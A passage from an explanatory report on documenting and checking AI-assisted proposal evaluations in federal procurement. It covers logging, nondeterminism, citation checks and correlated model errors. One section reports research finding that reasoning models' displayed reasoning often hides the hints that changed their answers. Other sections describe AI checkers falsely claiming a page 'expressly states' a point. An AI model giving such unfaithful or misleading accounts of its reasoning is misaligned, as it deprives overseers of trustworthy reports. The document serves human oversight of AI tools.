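Short retention makes sense because a breach could expose a draft evaluation for as long as the supplier stores it. Under the Procurement Integrity Act, officials may not knowingly disclose offerors' proposal information or source selection information before award. Source selection information includes technical evaluations of proposals, so a draft weakness needs the same protection as the proposal it describes.

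The agency can meet both needs by keeping the log in its own restricted system and having the supplier delete its copy. The contract with the supplier should let the agency export prompts, outputs, settings and times in a readable format, and suspend deletion when a protest is likely. It should also bar the supplier from training models on this material. The evaluator should export each session the same day, before the supplier deletes it or changes the tool.

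The log will contain offerors' confidential plans and draft criticisms of every offeror, so the agency should mark it as source selection information and limit access to people authorized to see the evaluation. The agency can still disclose the log in a protest. In the SOSi and Amentum case, GAO used a protective order, which restricts who may see sensitive material, and later published a version of its decision with confidential details removed.

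### Why the prompt alone is not enough

An agency that saves only the prompt and files may not be able to reproduce the tool's answer, because running the tool again can give a different one. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks at random among the likely ones. Once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. Thorne and colleagues' grant trial showed how much repeated scores can vary.

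Setting the randomness to zero makes the software pick the most likely token each time, which helps but does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one question to an open-weight model 1,000 times at zero randomness and got 80 different answers. The answers differed mainly because the number of other requests the server was handling changed. That number affects the order in which the server does its arithmetic, which affects rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly tied tokens comes next. The company removed the variation by rewriting parts of the software, but a customer who rents a commercial model usually can't.

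Other changes have larger effects. A supplier may update the model without changing its public name, or edit the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt. The retrieval software may pick different passages after an update. Months later, the original model may no longer exist.

Only the saved output can show what an evaluator saw. If Alder protests and the agency reruns Evaluator A's prompt, a new answer that correctly reports a four-hour response does not prove that she saw a correct answer in June. Repeating the error would make the tool a more likely source of it, but would still not show what she read. Repeated runs can help an engineer measure how often the tool makes the mistake.

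### Why displayed reasoning is not the evaluator's reason

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some tools show it to the user. An agency can't rely on this text to document a finding, because the model generates it just as it generates the finding, and it can be just as false. For Alder, it could read, "I checked the support section on page 22, which commits to next-business-day service," even though page 22 contains only a training plan.

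Displayed reasoning can also leave out what influenced an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may leave out less. Even so, an agency that wanted to rely on the reasoning would first have to show that its own tool's reasoning was complete.

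In source selection, the hidden influence could be a rival's proposal left in the same workspace, or an evaluator's remark that she expected the price to be too low. The model could then write a plausible technical reason for its finding without mentioning either.

PubK concludes that a model's displayed reasoning probably cannot replace the documented, independent judgement that FAR 15.308 requires. This is commentary rather than a ruling, but it would hold even if the displayed reasoning were perfectly accurate. Accurate reasoning would explain why the model produced a finding of a weakness, but the agency has to explain why its officials accepted that finding. The evaluator can do that in two sentences that cite the passage and the criterion.

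The log should still include any reasoning the tool displayed, because it may have persuaded someone who read it. That reasoning belongs in the full output field with the rest of the model's text, and the evaluator's own reason goes in the decision field.

### The case against keeping so much

Contracting officials argued about whether to keep evaluators' notes long before they had language models. Edwards quotes several experienced people who wanted to keep only the consensus report. They pointed out that an evaluator's first notes often contain misunderstandings, which the board corrects when it meets. If the agency keeps the notes, a protester's lawyer can present a discarded mistake as the evaluators' true opinion. One former board chair had thrown the individual notes away once the report was finished.

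This objection is stronger for AI logs. A person writes a few pages of notes, whereas a tool can draft fifty weaknesses in a minute. Some will concern the winner, and a losing offeror can use each one that the board rejected as a protest argument. Evaluators also have limited time. If they must explain every rejection, they may stop using an approved tool or switch to an unapproved one that keeps no log.

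GAO's position partly supports the objection. GAO has long held that agencies need not keep individual evaluators' notes if the final documents reasonably explain the agency's judgements, though an agency that destroys the notes does so at its own risk. The August 2026 records guidance likewise excludes rough notes that an evaluator never circulates or relies on. Edwards's view that notes considered during an evaluation appear to be federal records is therefore harder to defend for notes that only their writer saw.

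The court has been stricter. In *Pitney Bowes Government Solutions v. United States* (2010), a contracting officer had ordered the destruction of individual score sheets, as was his standard practice. The court held that the FAR's rules on contract files barred this and let the protester question government staff under oath. It also raised the possibility of spoliation, which means destroying evidence that a party should have kept. A court that finds spoliation may infer that the missing evidence would have helped the other side. The government avoided a spoliation finding only because it recovered the sheets from backup files. Since a company can take its protest to either forum, an agency that follows GAO's more relaxed approach risks being held to the court's stricter one.

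Some evidence also suggests that notes do less harm than officials fear. Edwards found 62 GAO protest decisions since 1989 that mentioned evaluators' notes or working papers, and GAO sustained the protest on any ground in only six. He concludes that the notes mostly helped the agency or did no harm. The count does not measure how many protests the notes provoked or how often an agency backed down before GAO decided, so it is weak evidence about the total harm.

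One of his more informative examples is a 2023 protest in which Accenture argued that evaluators' notes listed weaknesses in Deloitte's approach that the final report omitted. GAO rejected the argument because the evaluators had met right after each presentation to discuss the ratings and had all signed the report. An AI log could protect an agency against such a protest better than those notes, because it would give a reason for each weakness the board dropped, such as "Rejected, contradicted by page 14."

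Nobody appears to have measured how long such a log takes to keep. If six offerors each receive 40 AI-drafted findings and the three fields take two minutes per finding, the board would spend eight hours filling them in. Checking the passages would take much longer, but evaluators have to do that whether or not they record the result. An agency can reduce the work by requiring only a one-line entry for tasks that cannot affect a finding, such as correcting spelling.

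The log will sometimes help a protester win, so an agency that wants only to win protests may prefer not to keep one. If Evaluator A accepts the false weakness without opening page 14, her entry will have an empty field where the passage should be, and Alder's lawyers will find it. But the board's chair can find the same empty field before award, when correcting the mistake takes a few minutes.

Edwards's advice on notes also applies to AI logs. The plan for each competition should list the documents evaluators must create, explain how to preserve them and name the official responsible. The contracting officer should tell evaluators at the start that their working papers belong to the contract file, and get written legal advice before anyone deletes them.

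## How to check AI-assisted findings before award

An AI-use log can show that an evaluator opened page 14 before she accepted a finding, but a board still needs rules for which pages to open and what counts as support. The table lists seven steps in the order a board could follow them. Researchers have tested parts of some steps in other fields, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence on federal proposals.

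| Step | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the tool on past proposals | Any error the tool makes often | Rare errors, and errors specific to the new competition | Researchers test models this way on other documents |
| Have evaluators judge first | Claims that contradict an evaluator's notes, and gaps in AI summaries | False details that nobody's notes cover | Tested in medicine and other fields |
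| Trace each finding to a passage and a criterion | Invented weaknesses, false page references, unstated criteria, unsupported strengths | False claims of absence, and passages taken out of context | Models tested on legal citations; untested suggestion for evaluators |
| Search the whole proposal before accepting a claim of absence | False claims that the offeror omitted something | Passages with unexpected wording or in unsearchable images | Models tested on medical notes and contracts; untested suggestion for evaluators |
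| Compare treatment across offerors | Uneven credit, text from the wrong proposal, generic wording | An error that affects every offeror equally | Untested suggestion, based on GAO's standard for equal treatment |
| Have a second person review | The first reader's own misreadings | Errors that both readers took from the same AI text | Untested suggestion for AI-assisted findings |
| Remove doubtful findings and reconsider the award | Errors that could change the result | Influence that nobody wrote down | Untested suggestion, based on how GAO judges prejudice |

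### Testing the tool and the people who check it

Before a competition opens, the agency can run the tool on proposals from a finished one and have people who know those proposals judge every finding. A finding is sound if the proposal supports it and it relates to a stated criterion. Two measures summarise the results:

precision = sound findings the tool reported / all findings the tool reported

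recall = sound findings the tool reported / all sound findings the proposal supports

If a proposal supports 20 sound findings and the tool reports 25 findings, of which 15 are sound, its precision is 60 percent (15 of 25) and its recall is 75 percent (15 of 20). The agency should calculate precision separately for weaknesses, because subtracting it from 100 percent gives the share of reported weaknesses that are false. It should do the same for claims that something is missing from the proposal, because a good overall figure can hide errors in those claims.

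The old evaluation report is a poor answer key because it may contain mistakes. Fox and colleagues found this problem when they looked for reliable medical notes to test AI judges against. All 98 reference notes they audited, from two public collections, had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation transcript, and the collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. An agency should therefore build its key from the proposals themselves and add any sound finding that the tool produced and the reviewers had missed.

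If the agency adjusts the prompt or settings after seeing the results, it needs fresh proposals for the final test. *CiteCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific references, set its thresholds on 190 citations and reported results on another 792. The test also has to be fairly large, because a tool that makes no errors in 60 findings could still have a true error rate of about 5 percent.

A planted-error test measures how well evaluators check findings, not how accurate the AI tool is. The agency adds known false findings to a batch of drafts from an old competition and counts how many the evaluators catch. The planted errors should cover the main failure types, such as a wrong page number, a promise taken from a rival's proposal and a claim that something is missing when it is in an appendix.

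The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If evaluators catch 8 of 10 planted errors and also find 4 real ones, the batch probably had about 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 real errors, so about one remains. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. AI review systems have done worse on real errors than on planted ones, and if evaluators do too, the estimate is too low.

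People, rather than a model, should write the planted errors. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a model asked to corrupt legal passages often changed text unrelated to the citation under test. The agency should also keep planted errors out of live evaluations, where a forgotten one could reach the selection authority.

In the help-desk competition, testing the tool on proposals for the previous contract might have shown that it often misreads tables of response times. The evaluators would then have known to check any claim it made about response times against the original page.

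### Judging first and tracing each finding

Evaluators should read the proposals and file their own notes before they open the tool's output. Experiments in other fields support this order, but following it would not have exposed the false weakness in Alder's evaluation, because Evaluator A wrote no notes on response times.

Tracing each finding to its source would have exposed the unsupported weakness in Alder's evaluation. For each finding, the evaluator opens the cited page, copies the words that support the finding, names the solicitation criterion and explains the effect on performance. If she can't find a supporting passage, the finding stays out of the report until someone does. Under this rule, the board would have removed the weakness itself instead of only its page reference.

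The evaluator needs the current solicitation, with all its amendments, to tell whether the criterion is real. She also has to check that the passage exists and read the text around it to see whether it answers the criterion. In the TRAX competition, a quick search for "mirroring" would have seemed to confirm the mistaken weakness because, by TRAX's account, its proposal used the word in a different section.

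### How well software checks citations

Software can do some of the tracing, but it is much better at detecting citations to the wrong document than to the wrong page. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and changed either the cited case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then checked whether the text of the cited source supported the claim in each passage.

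The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in the court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in the briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the right topic. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time.

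When a stricter prompt required the models to check for the quoted words and judge the specific page, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations. The table applies the results for briefs to a board with 120 findings, six of them false, assuming the models would perform equally well on proposals.

| Checker | False findings flagged, of 6 | Sound findings flagged, of 114 | Share of flags that are right |
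|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 4.6 | 8.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0 | 13.6 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stricter prompt | 5.4 | 21.7 | 20% |

In every row, most flags would be wrong because sound findings greatly outnumber false ones. The flags would still be useful for deciding what to check first, but they would not justify skipping the unflagged findings, since each checker would miss roughly one to three false findings.

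A checker's explanation can also mislead. Verma examined wrong pages that GPT-5 had accepted and found that about two-thirds of the explanations falsely claimed that the page "expressly states" something. An evaluator who reads the explanation instead of the page would reasonably but wrongly feel reassured.

An ordinary text search could catch many of these errors without a language model. When the claim included a quotation and GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92 percent of the time. An agency could require every AI-drafted finding to include an exact quotation from the proposal, and have software search the cited page for it. Scanned pages and scrambled tables would cause some false alarms, and a real quotation can still fail to support the finding.

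*CiteAudit* (2026), another citation checker, has separate stages for extracting the claim, retrieving the source, matching and judging. It reports outperforming commercial and open-source tools, and the errors it reports include invented titles, wrong authors and invalid identifiers. In source selection, the document nearly always exists because the offeror submitted it, so the harder task is checking whether a page supports the finding.

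### Using a second model as the checker

An agency might ask a second model to review the first one's findings, then accept those on which both agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on picking the better of two answers. Three recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no link.

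At an error rate of 8 percent, that correlation means the second model is also wrong on about 60 percent of the items that the first gets wrong. With unrelated errors, the figure would be 8 percent. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation, r, into the number of independent judges that would carry as much evidence as n real ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three models were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were less correlated (0.21) and equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

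Choosing a different supplier may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Among the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across suppliers (0.42) as among three Google models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07. But a majority vote that included both kinds was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone, because the small models were often wrong.

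*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested decision models as a cheaper and faster way to score work against a rubric. Language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort, and using the two in sequence brought only small gains.

These studies tested judgements of quality more than claims about a document, so the exact figures may not apply to findings. In source selection, two models can also make the same error because they received the same faulty input. If extraction scrambled Alder's table on page 14, both will read the scrambled version. The second model should therefore receive the original pages and the current solicitation, without the first model's reasoning. Even if the two models agree, the evaluator should always check the passage personally.

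### Checking claims that something is missing

A finding that "the offeror does not address surge capacity" needs a different check, because no cited page can prove it. The evaluator should list what would count as addressing surge capacity, such as a commitment to add staff at busy times, a named reserve team, or a subcontractor who could supply one. She should then search the whole proposal for each item, including the appendices, tables and diagrams, using the original files rather than the text that the tool extracted.

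Fox and colleagues' experiments support this approach, at least for models. Changing the judging model's instructions or taking several votes did not make it useful for detecting facts missing from medical notes. Two methods that listed the facts and looked for each one did better. A system that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9 percent at roughly a tenth of the cost, but raised more false alarms. Such methods can assist a human search but can't replace it.

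The search has to cover the whole document. Even in the short medical notes, 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place.

Error rates also vary widely between models. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models answered "no related clause" when a commercial contract did contain one. The rate was 1.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 percent for two versions of GPT-4.1, but more than 30 percent for a small Qwen model. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, never made this mistake, but neither would a model that always returned some clause. An agency should therefore also measure how often its tool reports content that isn't there.

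A clean report from a compliance checker is also weak evidence that nothing is missing. Fu and colleagues found that models had more trouble noticing missing text when less of it was missing, and a single missing attachment may make a proposal deficient. People may be better at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, which is a reason to have an evaluator check for missing material.

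For Alder, the search would start with the solicitation's subject, which is how quickly the contractor restores service. The phrase "next business day" may not appear anywhere, but searching for "response", "restore" and "hours" would lead to the table on page 14. If that table were a scanned image, a text search would miss it and someone would have to look through the pages.

### Comparing offerors and adding a second reader

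An offeror may get no credit for something that earned its competitor credit, and checks on individual findings can't reveal this. To find such cases, the board's chair or the advisory council can make a grid with a row for each criterion and a column for each offeror. Each cell holds the relevant promise, its page number and the resulting finding. In the help-desk grid, the row for response times would show that Alder and its competitor both promised four hours, but one received a weakness and the other a strength.

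The comparison has to use the feature the agency credited. TRAX argued that its management was more streamlined than Southwest Range's because it proposed fewer labour hours for its programme office. GAO instead compared the reporting lines in the two organisation charts, because the Army had praised fast decisions rather than a small office. A grid that recorded only "streamlined management" for both companies would have hidden that difference.

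The grid also helps to find text from the wrong proposal. If a promise has no page number in its offeror's column, it probably came from another offeror's proposal. But if the tool applied the same unstated criterion to every offeror, the row would look consistent and reviewers could miss the error.

A second person should then review the findings that affect a rating or may appear in the decision document. She should receive the proposal, the solicitation and a neutral question, such as "What response time does Alder propose, and where?" She should not see the AI's draft or the first evaluator's answer until she has recorded her own. If she has already read the AI summary, the board should pick someone else.

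Two careful readers sometimes disagree even without AI. In Verma's study, three legal analysts labelled ten citations from each of two collections, and all three agreed on nine from one and eight from the other. The board therefore needs a rule for disagreements. It could have both readers review the passage together and record the reason for their conclusion. If they still disagree, it could treat the finding as doubtful.

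### Removing doubtful findings

The last step is to remove every finding that remains in doubt and check whether the ratings and the tradeoff still hold. GAO uses similar reasoning after award. It found the mistaken weakness in the TRAX case harmless, citing two earlier decisions, from 2016 and 2020, in which the selection authority had also not relied on the challenged weaknesses.

The Court of Federal Claims has also left awards in place despite mistakes. *DOE’s Misstep Didn’t Matter*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, describes a 2025 protest over a $128 million contract to run the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The court agreed that the Department of Energy had applied unstated criteria to part of the protester's proposal but concluded that the error did not affect the outcome.

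Before award, the agency can still correct its mistakes, so it should delete any finding it knows to be false, even if deleting it wouldn't change the result. The removal test is for findings the board can't confirm or refute, and it shows which of them need more work before the selection authority signs the decision.

Suppose the two readers of Alder's proposal disagree about whether the table on page 14 covers every fault or only urgent ones. The board removes the weakness and rerates the proposal under the solicitation's definitions, and the technical rating rises from "acceptable" to "good". The selection authority then rereads the tradeoff without the sentence about the competitor's faster response. If no other reason justifies the extra $2 million, the award depends on a disputed reading of one table. The agency should settle that reading before it goes further, if necessary by opening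 discussions and asking Alder.

The board should remove the doubtful findings both one at a time and all together, because removing either of two minor weaknesses may not change a rating, but removing both may. The board should also test doubtful strengths in the likely winner's evaluation, because a false strength can decide a tradeoff as easily as a false weakness can.

People who have already chosen a winner may easily decide that nothing would change, so someone who hasn't seen the original ratings can do the new rating more reliably. The selection authority must still reconsider the tradeoff personally and should write down why the remaining reasons are enough.

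### Why a random sample is not enough

A busy board may want to check a random sample of findings instead of all of them. Imagine 120 findings, six of them false, and a random check of 30. The sample leaves 90 findings unchecked, so the chance that a particular false finding is among them is 90 in 120. If it is, 89 of the other 119 findings are also unchecked, and so on. The chance that the sample misses all six is:

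(90/120) × (89/119) × (88/118) × (87/117) × (86/116) × (85/115) ≈ 0.17

The board would therefore find nothing wrong about 17 percent of the time. On average, the sample would contain 6 × 30/120 = 1.5 false findings, and the other 4.5 would stay in the report. For a 95 percent chance of catching all six, the board would have to check 119 of the 120 findings.

A board could check a sample first, then check every finding if the sample contains an error. In this example, that would trigger a full check 83 percent of the time, provided that the checkers recognise every false finding they see. But a sample with no errors would prove little about the remaining findings. Even with nine false findings, a sample of 30 would contain none of them about 7 percent of the time.

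Sampling also doesn't account for how much each finding matters. One false sentence in the tradeoff can decide an award, while ten about an eliminated offeror may not affect it. If the board can't check every finding, it should start with those that the selection authority will rely on, then check the deficiencies and any claims that a proposal lacks something.

Random samples work well for audits across many procurements that aim to measure a tool's error rate rather than clear a particular award. If an agency checks 30 findings from each of 40 competitions and 60 of the 1,200 are false, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a margin of error of a little over one percentage point. The margin will be wider if errors cluster, as they would if one office uploaded an outdated solicitation. An agency could repeat the audit after each model update and compare the results, or compare offices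 that use the tool with offices that don't.

### Comparing the finished report with the AI's text

An agency can also compare the board's draft report with the saved AI outputs before the selection authority receives it. National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny* reports that the court in the TRAX case made this comparison only after award and found near-identical sentences in the evaluation of one offeror.

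One simple method is to count how many runs of five consecutive words in a report sentence also appear in the AI's text. The tool wrote, "the offeror proposes a next-business-day response to reported faults". Suppose the board writes, "The offeror proposes a next-business-day response to reported faults, so users may face prolonged outages." With "next-business-day" counted as one word, the board's sentence has 15 words and 11 five-word runs. Five of those runs match because the first nine words are the same as the tool's. If the board copies an accurate sentence about Alder's training plan word for word, every run matches, so the true finding has more than twice the overlap of the false one.

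Overlap is therefore evidence that the two texts share a source, but it doesn't show that a finding is wrong. An auditor should exclude passages copied from the proposal or the solicitation, and use dated files to check which text came first. Running the same comparison on a report that the board wrote without AI also helps, because stock phrases alone will produce some matches.

High overlap with the AI draft doesn't prove that nobody exercised judgement. An evaluator may have opened the cited page, agreed with the draft and kept its wording because it was clear. Another may have changed every word without opening the proposal. Agencies can use the log to help distinguish these cases if it records which passage each evaluator checked.

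Before award, the comparison is most useful for listing copied sentences that have no checked passage in the log. The board can send each one back to the evaluator who adopted it. The other checks are still needed when overlap is low, because the comparison misses reworded errors.

### What the checks cost

George Mason University's article predicts that AI tools will save evaluators time and recommends that officials validate the output independently, but it gives no figures for the time saved or for the checking. Verma did not measure the cost of auditing citations. The following figures are therefore assumptions, which an agency should replace with its own.

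If 90 of a board's 120 findings cite a passage, checking them at five minutes each takes 7.5 hours. If the other 30 claim that something is missing from a proposal, checking them at 20 minutes each takes another 10 hours. A second reader who rechecks the most important third of all the findings adds about 6 hours, for a total of roughly 23.

The tool's precision can change the total checking time considerably. At 60 percent precision, the tool must draft 200 findings to produce 120 sound ones, and rejecting the other 80 takes about 12 more hours at the same average speed. Five evaluators who each save a full day on drafting would save 40 hours and spend about 35 on checking. If they each save only half a day, they would spend more time checking than they save on drafting.

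Evaluators who write their own findings must also connect them to the proposal, although they usually remember where they read something. A fair comparison would therefore count only the extra checking that AI use requires, including the checking of rejected drafts. It would also count the cost of a successful protest, after which an agency may have to repeat the evaluation and pay the protester's legal fees.

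The harder problem is that AI can save the most time when evaluators read less. An evaluator who reads only an AI summary may save days, but she can't form her own judgment of the proposal before seeing the AI's output, and she would find it hard to notice what the summary omits. If she reads the whole proposal, the tool can save time mainly on drafting, formatting and simple compliance checks. Portugal's officials became more productive with their extraction tool, but the claims they checked were far simpler than contract proposals.

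An agency can reduce checking time by asking the tool for less. Evaluators could write their own findings first, then ask only for points they may have missed. Twenty such points would take about three hours to check at the speeds assumed above. If time runs out, the board can omit unchecked AI-drafted points, because no rule requires it to use them. It should do so for every offeror, since omitting them for only some would create the uneven treatment that the comparison is meant to detect.
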